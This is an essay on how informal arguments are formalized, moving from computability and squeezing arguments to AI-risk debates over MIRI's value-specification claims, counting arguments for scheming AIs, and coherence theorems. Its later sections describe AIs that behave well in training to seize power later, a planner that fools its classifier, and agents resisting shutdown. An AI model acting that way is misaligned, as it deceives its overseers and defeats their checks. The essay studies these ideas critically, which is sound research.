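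Kurt Gödel called Church's proposed definition of computability "thoroughly unsatisfactory", as Church reported in a letter to Kleene on 29 November 1935. Gödel suggested stating the generally accepted properties of computability as axioms and working from those instead. There was good reason to want more than Church offered, since Ackermann's function had shown that a class of functions can contain all the usual examples of computable functions and still leave one out.

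Church published the proposal in *An unsolvable problem of elementary number theory* (1936), with a second formal notion, *general recursiveness*, beside the first. Gödel himself had presented this second notion in 1934, developing an idea of Jacques Herbrand's. A function is general recursive if one can derive all its values from a set of equations by fixed rules. Kleene, with some help from Church and J. Barkley Rosser, had proved that the two notions pick out the same functions, though two definitions may agree because they both leave out the same thing.

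Alan Turing's 1936 paper gave a reason to think that nothing was missing. A "computer" was then a person who did calculations, and Turing analysed what such a person can do with a pencil and squared paper. The person can use only finitely many symbols, because with infinitely many, some would look too alike to tell apart. He can take in only a limited number of squares at once, and only finitely many states of mind affect what he does. The symbols he sees and his state of mind determine his next step, which may be to change a symbol, shift his attention by a limited distance, or enter another state of mind. Turing then described a machine that works similarly on a paper tape, one square at a time, and argued that it can imitate every such step. So if a person working within these limits can calculate a function, some Turing machine can calculate it too.

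Turing also sketched a proof that his machines compute exactly the functions in Church's class. Church's *Review of On computable numbers with an application to the Entscheidungsproblem* states that the three notions are equivalent and that Turing's has the advantage of making the match with the ordinary idea immediately evident. Gödel accepted Turing's analysis and later said that only Turing's paper had completely convinced him.

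This case shows that the paradox of adequate formalization is less strict than its name suggests. The exact notion seems to cover the same functions as the informal one, but it let logicians prove new results. Church and Turing each showed that no step-by-step method can decide, for every formula of elementary logic, whether it is valid. De Benedetto, who treats Turing's work as an explication, says that such a proof needed an exact notion because it has to cover all computable functions.

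### Trapping an informal notion between two formal ones

The logician Georg Kreisel showed how one can argue that a formal notion matches an informal one exactly. *Squeezing arguments*, as philosophers call them, have a simple structure, which Heck (2015), in *The squeezing argument in Frege*, sets out in general terms. Let I be the informal notion. Find a formal notion Q that is clearly sufficient for I, and another formal notion R that is clearly necessary for it. Treating each notion as the set of things it applies to, we have

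Q ⊆ I ⊆ R.

If a mathematician can then prove that everything in R is also in Q, the three sets are the same, so the set I has exact boundaries even though nobody defined it exactly.

Kreisel's own case was logical validity. *On the methodology of informal rigour* (2021) traces the argument to a paper he published in 1967. Informally, a formula is valid if it is true in every structure, however we interpret its non-logical words. Logicians usually define validity as truth in all structures that are *sets*. This definition might count too many formulas as valid, because some structures, such as the universe of all sets, are too large to be sets, and a formula could be false in one of those. Kreisel's lower bound, Q, is provability in a standard system of rules, since each rule plainly preserves validity. His upper bound, R, is truth in all set-sized structures, since a formula that is false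 in one of them is certainly not valid. Gödel's completeness theorem had already established that every formula of elementary logic that is true in all set-sized structures is provable. The two bounds therefore coincide, so restricting the definition to sets doesn't change which formulas of elementary logic are valid.

Peter Smith has applied the same method to computability. Anything a Turing machine computes is computable in the informal sense, because a person could follow the machine's instructions. For the upper bound, one can take a more permissive machine, such as one that can rearrange its storage as it works, and prove that it computes nothing more than a Turing machine does. Smith claims in *Squeezing Church's Thesis Again* (2010) that this amounts to an informal proof of Church's proposal, and admits that few people agree.

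The doubts concern the steps that mention the informal notion. Chow (2016), in *Counterfactuals in relative computability theory*, replied to Heck that only the part of the argument about precisely defined sets is mathematical. Someone still has to affirm the bridging claim that the informal notion lies between the two sets, which no theorem can establish. *Squeezing arguments and the plurality of informal notions* raises a different problem: there may be several informal notions of validity, and the argument does not single one out.

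These doubts don't undo the practical success, and the reasons people agreed in this case are fairly clear. Logicians already agreed on thousands of examples, so they could test a proposed definition without first settling a theory. A single computable function that the definition left out would have refuted it, and people looked for one. Gödel rejected Church's version but said what sort of thing would satisfy him, and Turing's limits on a human calculator were close to it. People could accept those limits before they knew what followed from them. Computability may also be unusually well suited to formalization. Smith (2010), in *Squeezing arguments*, observes that some concepts have, or appear to have, entirely definite boundaries even though we learn them only from rough explanations and a few examples. Computability is his first example.

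It is much less clear that "goal", "agent" or "planning" is like this. Soares and Carlsmith could not agree on what counts as planning.

### Is there an exact theory of intelligence to find?

Alignment researchers disagree about whether their central concepts will ever have exact versions. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, is optimistic. In his 2022 essay *Why Agent Foundations?*, he calls the right mathematical definition of an idea its "true name", and he recognizes a true name by whether it holds up under strong optimization. Most measures don't, because people who aim at a measure tend to find ways of raising it that miss its purpose, a tendency known as Goodhart's law. Wentworth thinks a true name would not have this problem.

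One of his examples is mutual information, which measures how much one variable tells us about another:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) · log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y)) ].

Mutual information can detect dependence that correlation, a cruder measure of the same idea, misses. Let X be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let Y = X². The correlation between X and Y is zero because the positive and negative values of X cancel out. But X determines Y, and their mutual information is about 0.92 bits. Now suppose an engineer uses a powerful search program to design a device whose output reveals nothing about a secret. If she requires only zero correlation, the program may return a device whose output leaks information about the secret, as Y does about X. Requiring zero mutual information rules out such a device, because the output and the secret must then be statistically independent.

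Wentworth's standard is in one respect stricter than Carnap's similarity. Carnap asks whether the new concept works in most of the cases where people used the old one, while Wentworth asks whether it works in the odd cases that an optimizer would seek out. This matters for arguments about AI, which often concern systems that optimize strongly. But the standard does not replace the informal idea, because someone has to recognize that the device is leaking before she can say that correlation was the wrong measure. A definition that has survived every attempt to break it so far may also fail a later one.

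Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, doubts that intelligence has a true name. His 2018 essay *Realism about rationality* contrasts momentum, which physicists can define exactly in terms of mass and velocity, with evolutionary fitness, which biologists can define only roughly because it depends on so many details of the organism and its surroundings. Ngo uses "realism about rationality" to mean the view that intelligence is more like momentum, and he thinks many people in the field hold this view without good reason.

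If Ngo is right, every formal version of "agent" will fail somewhere, and whoever made the informal argument will always be able to say where. Critics could still challenge that argument, just as biologists can show that a particular claim about fitness is false without an exact theory of fitness. The same failures would also weaken any argument for AI danger that rests on theorems about ideal agents. Either way, a formal version can capture an argument without an exact theory of intelligence, because it has to match the informal concept only in the cases the argument uses.

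### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

People often formalize even precise ideas wrongly. Mathematicians have begun to translate their work into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. But the computer cannot check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. For example, subtraction on the natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. A translator who forgets this can turn a true statement into a false one, or a hard problem into a trivial one.

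Researchers use miniF2F, a set of 488 mathematics problems, to test how well AI systems prove theorems. Many of the problems come from school competitions, and each is stated in both ordinary and formal language. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, compared the two versions and found discrepancies in more than half of the problems. That count includes simplifications and outright errors, and some of the faults were in the informal statements, so it does not show that half of the formal statements were false. A typical simplification turns "find the number" into "prove that the number is 5", so the system no longer has to find the number.

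These problems are short and have settled meanings, and nobody had a motive to misread them. Formalizing a contested essay is harder, and the person doing it may want a particular result. A valid derivation from their premises is therefore weak evidence about the essay until someone has compared the premises with the text.

### Three tests of capture

A formal version captures an argument when a verdict on the formal version is also a verdict on the original. The work on concepts suggests three tests of whether this is so:

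1. The formal version and the original agree on clear cases.
2. Each formal premise does the work that its informal counterpart did.
3. The author declares every departure from the original, and no departure decides the verdict.

The test of clear cases comes from Carnap's similarity requirement and Tarski's conditions. A case is clear if both sides accept it before they know which side it helps. Ackermann's function is a reason to include unusual cases in the test, if people agree about those too.

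The second test concerns the premises, because two versions can agree on every clear case and still reach their conclusions for different reasons. The premise version of the shutdown sentence relies on an agent being unable to do anything for its goal while it is off. The small model only counts outcomes, so its result would be the same for *any* option that leads to a single outcome, even one that leaves the agent running. Refuting the model's way of counting would therefore not refute the reason in the premise.

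The third test is to change a departure from the informal idea and see whether the verdict changes. The shutdown model assumes that every outcome's score comes from the same distribution, which the original sentence never mentioned. Changing that assumption reversed the result, so the verdict depends on it, and declaring the assumption does not help. The odd fact that {x} is a member of (x, y) does not matter in this way, because mathematicians could switch to another definition of the ordered pair and keep all their theorems about pairs.

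A formal version that fails one of these tests may still be useful in Carnap's sense, as a tool for some other task. It may also capture part of the argument. If it differs from the original in only one premise, a critic's verdict on the others can still stand, but the critic has to show that the original argument depends on them.

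## When a formal version is a straw man

People who think a formal version fails to capture their argument usually call it a straw man. Argumentation theorists use that term for several different faults, and establishing each one requires different evidence.

### Misstating, selecting and inventing

In the familiar kind of straw man, a critic misstates someone's argument and then refutes the misstatement. *Two Forms of the Straw Man* (Talisse and Aikin, 2006) added the *weak man*, in which the critic reports an argument accurately but misleads people by presenting a weak opponent as the best the other side has. *Straw Men, Weak Men, and Hollow Men* (Aikin and Casey, 2011) described a third fault, the *hollow man*, in which the critic refutes a view that nobody has put forward.

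Bensinger's and Erhardt's arguments show how the three differ. Bensinger assumes only that AIs steer towards outcomes, so a critic who attributes utility functions to him and then refutes those is attacking a straw man. Erhardt did assume utility functions, so a critic who refutes his version represents him fairly, but turns it into a weak man by claiming that this defeats the whole case for ruin. Some defenders of the coherence arguments complain that their critics do the same. A critic who attacks "the doomers' belief that machines will come to hate us", without naming anyone who believes it, is probably attacking a hollow man.

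Aikin and Casey point out that all three have honest counterparts. A modeller simplifies an argument to see how it works. A teacher gives her students a weak argument because they can find the flaw in it, though *How often do we (philosophy professors) commit the straw man fallacy?* (2008) asks whether ordinary teaching of this kind is sometimes unfair. A philosopher answers an objection that nobody has made yet. Whether such moves are unfair depends mostly on what the critic does next. In *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014), Aikin and Casey count trying to end the argument with the person misrepresented as part of the fallacy. An honest modeller says what she changed, limits her verdict to the simplified version, and leaves the originator room to answer.

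Someone can also make an opponent's argument stronger than it was. Aikin and Casey (2016), in *Straw Men, Iron Men, and Argumentative Virtue*, call this an *iron man* when it is inappropriate. A sympathetic formalizer can easily make this mistake by supplying the missing premises that turn a loose essay into a valid proof, and she may end up defending an argument the essayist never had.

According to *Straw man* (Aikin and Casey, 2017), one can detect a misrepresentation only by knowing the correct representation. When an argument is informal, the two sides disagree about what the correct representation is. The person who made the argument knows best what he meant, but he also has a stake in how it is interpreted.

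### Monster-barring

Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of mathematics, described the opposite fault in *Proofs and Refutations*. The book is a dialogue in which a teacher and his students discuss Euler's formula for solids with flat faces. If V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces, then

V − E + F = 2.

A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. One student offers a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it, for which the sum is 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Another student, Delta, replies that this is a monster, not a polyhedron. He now defines a polyhedron as a surface, and the hollow cube has two. When his classmates find a surface that breaks the formula, he tightens the definition again. Lakatos calls this *monster-barring*. It lets Delta keep the formula, but nobody can tell in advance which shapes the formula applies to.

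Lakatos thought some corrections were legitimate. A better response than evasion starts from the proof, which removes one face and stretches the rest of the surface flat, as if it were rubber. The hollow cube cannot be stretched flat this way, so the counterexample shows which step fails, and the class can add "can be stretched flat" to the theorem as a condition. The corrected theorem excludes the hollow cube for a reason connected with the proof. Someone could still refute it, because it gives a definite number for every shape that meets the condition.

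*Disowning* is an originator's or author's statement that a formal version is not, or is no longer, what they mean. It can be a fair protest against a straw man or a piece of monster-barring, and "I never meant that" sounds the same in both cases. Two questions help to tell them apart:

- Does anything the originator wrote before the criticism support the reading they now give?
- Does the corrected argument still commit its author to something that could turn out false?

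If earlier texts do not support the new reading, the originator has probably changed position, which is fine if they admit it. If the corrected argument commits its author to nothing, it has the same problem as Delta's formula. An originator can pass one test and fail the other, since they may have meant an empty claim all along.

### What MIRI wrote about human values

Language models such as GPT-4 answer ordinary moral questions sensibly, and some people took this as a refutation of MIRI. They argued that MIRI predicted AI would not understand human values, that GPT-4 understands them fairly well, and that MIRI was therefore wrong. In May 2024 Yudkowsky disowned the prediction in a note at the top of his 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. He wrote that the essay is about how much information it takes to describe human values, not about what a superintelligence could understand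 or predict.

Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), the most careful attempt to hold MIRI to its older writings, calls that premise a straw man. Barnett focuses instead on *value identification*, by which he means giving a machine an explicit function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person can. An AI can understand values without providing such a function, because it might lie or stay silent. GPT-4 comes close to providing one, since anybody can describe an outcome to it and read its judgement. Barnett argues that MIRI expected two hard problems, specifying this function and getting an AI to care about it, and that GPT-4 makes the first look easier than MIRI had claimed. He does not say that GPT-4 cares about human values.

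Yudkowsky is right that the older texts did not predict that an AI would fail to understand what people want. In the 2007 essay, a person in a wheelchair whose mother is trapped in a burning building has an "Outcome Pump", a device that resets time until a chosen outcome happens. The device can't be given instructions in English, so the user defines the wish by the mother's distance from the centre of the building. The building explodes and throws her body a long way. The device has no mind, so the story can hardly be a prediction about what a mind would fail to understand. Bensinger titled a 2013 essay *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. MIRI's 2017 technical agenda, which Barnett quotes, said that it is not enough for a system to be smart enough to work out its intended goals, because someone must also build it to pursue them. The agenda gave the example that people who learn why natural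 selection made sex pleasurable do not give up contraceptives.

But the same texts show that MIRI also thought specification was hard. In the 2007 essay Yudkowsky tries one patch after another on the wish and concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." Bensinger's genie carries out exactly the utility function its programmers wrote, but doesn't care what they meant by it. In a 2016 paper Soares wrote that "safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk he described the enchanted broom from Disney's *Fantasia*, which floods the room because Mickey Mouse has told it only to fill a cauldron, as "pretty realistic" for fictional AI. He also said that the critical work lay mostly in designing a good process for learning values and in connecting it correctly to the part of the system that maximizes. Soares later recalled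 that people had argued "the hard bit is in making it care", which describes one of those two jobs.

It is less clear how hard MIRI thought specification would be. The 2017 agenda says that nobody could write out human intentions by hand, but that a system might learn them from data, as systems already learned to recognize cats. So MIRI had not ruled out a machine that picks out good outcomes. An Arbital article from the same period describes an ideal function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns its value to us, and adds that this "probably solves the whole problem". Barnett can reasonably cite that as evidence of how valuable MIRI thought such a function would be, though "the whole problem" may mean only value identification, and GPT-4's answers to questions in text fall far short of that ideal. Readers at the time took specification to be central. In *But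 exactly how complex and fragile*, Katja Grace describes "the traditional argument" as the claim that it is hard to write down what future we want, and that getting it slightly wrong would make most futures worthless.

In the comments on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Yudkowsky began his answer to Barnett by denying a claim Barnett had not made. He wrote that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard to get a superintelligence to predict what humans approve of, and that anyone who had concluded otherwise from close reading should "back up and start over". Barnett replied by quoting the sentences where he had already granted this. He guessed that Yudkowsky was answering a stock character representing everyone who had made the cruder argument to him before.

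Another commenter thought both sides were overlooking timing. Everybody agreed that Yudkowsky expected a superintelligence to understand people, so the dispute was about what AI would understand before then. MIRI's record is worse on that question. In 2010, Yudkowsky answered "Well said" when someone remarked that controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English. Bensinger has since conceded that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to handle language as well as GPT-4 does so early. The older texts therefore give real support for attributing to MIRI the claim that this ability would arrive only shortly before AGI, and language models are evidence against that claim.

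### What the corrected argument commits MIRI to

Yudkowsky's corrected argument is that developers have no reliable way to put a chosen goal into an AI's preferences, and that the complexity of human values makes this worse. Complexity matters only if developers have partial control. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they can set each bit of an AI's goal correctly with probability 0.99, independently of the others. A goal that takes 10 bits to describe will come out right with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 percent, and a 1,000-bit goal with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004 percent. With no control, alignment would fail even if human values were simple, because each bit would be right only half the time and even the 10-bit goal would come out right only about once in a thousand tries.

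Barnett answers that the developers may need very few bits. He accepted a suggestion from someone in the discussion that a short piece of code that calls GPT and asks it what is good could now point to roughly human values. A defender of MIRI objected that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is just as short, and nobody thinks it solves any part of alignment. Another reader thought the comparison unfair because a person on the phone is slower than the AI and doesn't know what the AI is doing, while a language model could be part of the AI's own thinking. In a later exchange with Barnett, Yudkowsky objected that any function that points to human values has to exist somewhere in the physical world, and that an AI rewarded when a human presses a button may discover that drugging the human works as well as pleasing him.

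They disagree about whether a system can be made to care about what a short pointer refers to. This is a question about AI rather than about who wrote what, and evidence can bear on it. Yudkowsky named two developments that had changed his mind somewhat. The success of deep learning made him much more pessimistic, because nobody can easily see what a neural network is doing. The prospect of language models at the centre of powerful AI made him slightly more hopeful, because human sentences might then play an essential part in the system's thinking. Vojta Kovarik, who shares MIRI's reading of the argument, wrote that he would change his view if developers could make language models impossible to jailbreak (talk out of their safety rules) without extra filters on inputs or outputs.

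Yudkowsky was therefore mostly fair in disowning the view about superintelligence that some critics attributed to him, since he never held it. His corrected argument does rule something out, although *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett et al., 2025) argues that he and Soares present no theory that data could refute. But his reply did not fully answer Barnett, who had asked about specification. Barnett concluded that the complexity of values shows only that an AI must learn them instead of having them typed in, and nearly everything Yudkowsky said in reply is compatible with that.

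### Counting possible goals

A counting argument infers that something is likely because there are many more ways for it to happen than not to happen. Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* discusses such an argument about *schemers*, AIs that behave well during training to gain power later. An AI that behaves well because it wants what its developers want must have a fairly specific goal, but a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because almost any such goal gives it a reason to behave well until training is over. In that sense there are more possible schemers, so other things equal we should expect training to produce one.

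Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied with a parody. A neural network that gives right answers on new examples must compute a fairly specific function, but one that has merely memorized its training examples (*overfitting*) can give any answers on new ones. In that sense there are more networks that overfit, so by the parody's reasoning we should expect training to produce one of them.

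Their example is a network that learns to add two four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of such numbers (counting from 0000) and 19,999 possible sums. The training set contained 992 problems, which leaves

19,999⁹⁹'⁹⁹⁹'⁰⁰⁸

functions that answer every training problem correctly. Almost none of them get even half of the remaining problems right. The network learned to add anyway. Nor is the explanation that networks are unable to compute the bad functions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately rewarded networks for failing on examples outside the training set, and obtained ones that were nearly perfect on the training examples and no better than chance on new ones. These bad networks lay close to the good ones that ordinary training finds.

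Belrose and Pope blame the *principle of indifference*, the rule that we should give outcomes equal probabilities if we have no reason to favour any of them. The probability of scheming then depends on how we divide up the outcomes. Scheming can come out almost certain if we count goals, but its probability is 50 percent if we count only "it schemes" and "it doesn't".

### Counting with weights

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, thought that Belrose and Pope should have counted algorithms, the different ways of computing a function, instead of functions, which are complete tables of inputs and outputs. Many more algorithms compute a simple function than a complicated one.

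A small case shows how much this changes. Take ten inputs, each of which gets the label yes or no. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible functions. Suppose training fixes eight of the labels. Two are left open, so four functions remain, and one of the four is correct on both. With equal weights its probability is 25 percent. Now weight each function by 2⁻ᴸ, where L is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Let the correct function need 3 bits, because it follows a simple rule, and let the other three need 8 bits each. The probability of the correct one becomes

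2⁻³ / (2⁻³ + 3 × 2⁻⁸) ≈ 0.91.

This is still a kind of counting. If every program is written as a string of exactly 8 bits, the 3-bit program leaves five bits that can be anything, so 2⁵ = 32 strings compute the correct function. Each of the other functions has only one string, so the correct function has 32 of the 35 strings, again 91 percent. Steven Byrnes, reviewing the essay after the release of GPT-5, called the counting and simplicity arguments "two sides of the same coin" for this reason. Another reviewer, who had rated the essay +9 for its parody, lowered the rating to +1 after reading Byrnes.

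The parody therefore refutes a count with equal weights but not a weighted one. Whether that makes it a straw man depends on what people had argued before. The passage Belrose and Pope quote from Carlsmith has no weights in it, and they read it fairly. But on the same page of his report, he also argues, in what he calls a "hazy" version, that there seem to be lots of ways for a model to end up a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantive weight without some further story about why training would avoid them. Commenting on a draft of their essay, he told them he found this version the most compelling. They included it in the essay and answered it, so they did not address only a weak version of his argument.

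Other defenders pointed to older discussions in which people had measured the complexity of goals in bits, and so could not have meant to weight all goals equally. A critic wondered whether those were arguments about simplicity rather than counting. The reviewer with the changed rating also worried about the name "counting argument". Most lottery tickets lose, so yours will probably lose, but that inference works because every ticket has the same chance. If any sound argument from probabilities can be a counting argument, the term no longer names a kind of reasoning that someone could show to be bad. Appealing to weights looks a little like monster-barring, but the weights were not invented to escape the parody, and they make the argument easier to attack because a critic can now ask where they come from.

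In the same essay, Belrose and Pope object that "simple" may just mean "likely", in which case calling something simple gives no reason to think it likely. Otherwise, "simple" has to refer to what training favours, which has to be tested by experiment.

### What the weights leave open about goals

The ten-input example explains why networks can generalize even though bad functions are far more numerous. It does not tell us which goals training produces. Suppose that 1,001 possible goals would all lead to perfect behaviour in training, that only one is the intended goal, and that each of the others takes 20 bits to specify. The probability of the intended goal then depends on its own length:

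| Length of the intended goal | Probability that training produces it |
|---|---|
| 20 bits | 0.1% |
| 12 bits | 20% |
| 8 bits | 80% |

The numbers are invented, and neither side has measured the real ones. Belrose doubts that they are the right thing to measure. She wrote in a comment that she would be "shocked" if neural networks' preference for simple functions had anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes something (L in the example). Hubinger uses that measure, but he acknowledged that his assumptions might be wrong and that he had no airtight proof that deception is likely.

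The parody is also weakened by a difference between goals and functions. A developer can catch a network that has learned to add badly by giving it new sums, but a capable schemer would get those right too. Byrnes argues that for such an AI every goal is compatible with all the training problems, because giving the right answers is the best way to serve any goal. He allows that this applies only to systems able to scheme, and agrees that the counting argument is negligible evidence if something else prevents scheming. He also grants that deception takes more computation than honesty, since the AI has to track both the truth and its story, and that this counts against schemers, though perhaps by a tiny amount.

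The available experiments are on simpler systems. In a 2023 study of goal misgeneralization, Langosco and colleagues trained an AI to collect a coin always placed at the right-hand end of a video game level. It learned to go right whether or not the coin was there. Moving the coin in just a couple of percent of the training games fixed the problem. A vast number of other strange goals would also have fitted those games, and the AI learned none of them. This is good evidence against the idea that training picks at random from all the goals that fit, but weak evidence about schemers because, as Byrnes says, scheming was far beyond an AI of that kind.

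Belrose and Pope object more basically that there may be no goals to count. They reject "goal realism", the view that an AI has a goal stored somewhere which explains the rest of its behaviour, and think that "goal" is only a convenient description of patterns in what the system does. They imagine a hospital planner in which a language model proposes many operation plans and a classifier picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. One could say that this system has the goal of avoiding lawsuits. But if it searches through more and more plans, it will find ones that fool the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, rather than start plotting to blackmail the hospital. If future AIs are like this planner, the table above does not apply to them. But the example shows only that *some* systems with an internal score do not pursue it in the flexible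 way that scheming requires, and Byrnes's argument is about systems that already plan well.

None of these results refutes Carlsmith's hazy version outright, because it does not depend on any particular set of weights. It also commits him to much less, since he gives no number for "substantive weight" and admits that the argument is "not especially principled". Belrose and Pope apply their parody to this version too, pointing out that there were also lots of ways for networks to overfit. This works against anyone who treats the hazy argument as strong evidence for scheming, but less well against someone who uses it only to say that scheming needs to be ruled out, because people did eventually rule out overfitting by testing. Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 percent or less, and rebutting an argument for scheming is not enough to support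 that estimate. They also offer some direct evidence about training. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour drastically on noticing a subtle sign that it could now escape.

Recent restatements have mostly gone back to the version without weights. The online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book says that an AI would steer towards something other than what it was trained for because "there are many ways to perform well in training." In the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, the reviewer who had changed his rating asked why this argument would not equally rule out image recognition, or language models that follow instructions in other languages after training on instructions in English. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, gives a more cautious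 general form: if there are many more Xs than Ys in a space, then we are much more likely to get an X, "absent any strong reason to expect Ys". Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares counting arguments in general to a creationist argument that counts the possible proteins, notes that hardly any of them work, and concludes that nature could not have found the working ones at random.

The creationist is wrong because natural selection does not pick proteins at random. He ignores a strong reason to expect the rare outcome, whereas the 2026 version explicitly allows for such a reason. With addition, training a model on examples and testing it on new ones provides one. Belrose and Pope think the same evidence is enough for the goals of an AI that understands it is in training, but Byrnes thinks it is not.

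## Coherence arguments: a false premise or a weak version

Coherence arguments are about how a capable agent will pursue its goals, whatever they are, while counting arguments are about which goals an AI will have. Informally, the argument is that such an agent won't waste things it values, so it will behave like an expected utility maximizer. Yudkowsky illustrates this kind of waste with what philosophers call a *money pump*. A man prefers onions to pineapple on his pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. He will pay a penny to swap a mushroom pizza for a pineapple one, another to swap that for onion, and a third to swap back to mushroom, which leaves him with his original pizza and three fewer pennies.

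Yudkowsky and others concluded that any agent whose choices do not fit the utility-maximizing pattern can lose things it values in some similar way. This matters to the case for ruin because they expect an expected utility maximizer to gather resources and resist being shut down or altered.

### Thornley's reconstruction

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, set the argument out as two premises and a conclusion. Elliott Thornley, who posts online as EJT, is a philosopher who has worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. In paraphrase:

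1. There are theorems, called coherence theorems, which state that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximizing expected utility.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. Therefore sufficiently advanced artificial agents can be represented as maximizing expected utility.

A strategy is *dominated* if another available strategy is better in at least one respect the agent cares about and worse in none. The pizza buyer's three swaps are dominated by keeping his money.

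Thornley denies premise 1. He went through the theorems that people cite for it and found that none of them states it. The best known is by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns preferences between *lotteries*, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. According to the theorem, an agent can be represented as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms:

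- *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, the agent likes at least one of them at least as much as the other.
- *Transitivity*: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- *Independence*: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble that gives X with some probability and otherwise Z to the same gamble with Y in place of X.
- *Continuity*: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse than Y.

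The theorem connects two descriptions of an agent, the axioms and the utility function. It does not involve waste or establish what happens to an agent that violates an axiom. The other theorems on Thornley's list also fail to establish premise 1, for various reasons.

| Theorem or argument | What it establishes | Why it does not supply premise 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Savage; Bolker–Jeffrey | Preferences that satisfy certain axioms fit expected utility maximization | It does not concern dominated strategies |
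| Dutch book arguments | An agent whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss | They constrain beliefs, not preferences |
| Cox | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms behave like probabilities | It concerns neither preferences nor dominated strategies |
| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some probability distribution that rules out no circumstance | It assumes complete and transitive preferences from the start |

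The complete class theorem comes closest, since it connects domination with expected utility. But it applies only to agents that already satisfy two of the axioms.

A defender of premise 1 can try to support it with money-pump arguments, one for each axiom. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published a book of these arguments in 2022. Thornley replies that their conclusions are not theorems, because they rest on assumptions about how agents choose, which may be false. He adds that Gustafsson's arguments for Transitivity, Independence and Continuity all assume that the agent's preferences are complete, so they lose a premise if the argument for Completeness fails.

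### The egg and the album

Completeness requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. Thornley argues that an agent can also lack a preference without being indifferent, even though it has to do something when faced with the two options. If it were indifferent, slightly improving one option would make it prefer that option. An agent that lacks a preference in the other way might still have none after the improvement.

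A person choosing between two pots that each hold ten dollars won't mind which she gets. She is *indifferent* between them, so any improvement to one pot, such as an extra dollar, will make her prefer it. She may also have no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. But if she still has none when someone adds a dollar to the egg, or scratches it slightly, she has a *preferential gap* between the two. Completeness rules out such gaps.

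Let A− be the scratched egg. She prefers A to A−, but has no preference between A and B or between A− and B. No utility function fits this pattern, because it would have to give B the same score as both A and A− while scoring A higher than A−.

The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for such preferences in 1997. The woman owns A. Someone offers to swap it for B and, if she accepts, will then offer to swap B for A−. She knows about both offers from the start. Either swap is consistent with her preferences, but if she makes both, she ends up with a scratched egg when she could have kept a perfect one. If she decides on each swap by tossing a coin, she makes both one time in four.

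But her preferences do not require her to take the loss either. She can adopt a policy of refusing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. She turned down A when she took the album, and A−, the scratched egg, is worse than A, so she keeps the album. This doesn't go against her preferences, because she has none between the album and A−.

Thornley proves that the policy never requires an agent to act against a preference if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can work out what it would do at each later step. Suppose the agent turns down A and must then choose between B and C. The policy rules out B because B is worse than A, so the agent has to take C. This goes against a preference only if C is worse than B. But then, by transitivity, C is also worse than A, so an agent that looked ahead would have taken A rather than be left with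 two worse options.

The pizza buyer could also decide in advance to refuse the last swap, but he would then be refusing a pizza he prefers to the one he has. Thornley notes that an agent with gaps in its preferences can stick to a plan just by choosing between options where it has no preference, whereas an agent with cyclic preferences must at some point choose against a preference.

### Yudkowsky's counterexample

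In the comments on *There are no coherence theorems*, Yudkowsky offered to supply the missing theorem. For Transitivity, he gave the penny pump. For Completeness, he said that whenever an agent could not compare two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped to complete a cycle, and the agent would have no reason to object. He said that adding these two pumps to the complete class theorem gives at least one coherence theorem, and that Thornley's title is therefore false.

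The agent does have a reason to object, as another commenter pointed out, because it may have no preference between two goods and still prefer not to be exploited. The policy described above is a rule based on that preference, and Yudkowsky's money pump for Completeness does not work against an agent that follows it.

Thornley also replied that the penny pump rules out only cycles, while Transitivity requires more. An agent that prefers A to B and B to C but has a preferential gap between A and C violates Transitivity without having a cycle. One reader tried to exploit such an agent by first offering it a choice between A and C. If it takes C, it will pay a penny to trade up to B and another to trade up to A, ending with the A it could have had for free. But an agent that knows the offers in advance can see that choosing C means ending up with A minus two pennies, so it will choose A.

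Yudkowsky then asked for a more concrete account of what a powerful agent would do that was incoherent but not dominated. He argued that one could equally say the theorem does not apply to a rock, because a rock has no preferences. Thornley replied that a rock can count as indifferent between all options, which makes its preferences complete, and he repeated the abstract case of A, A− and B.

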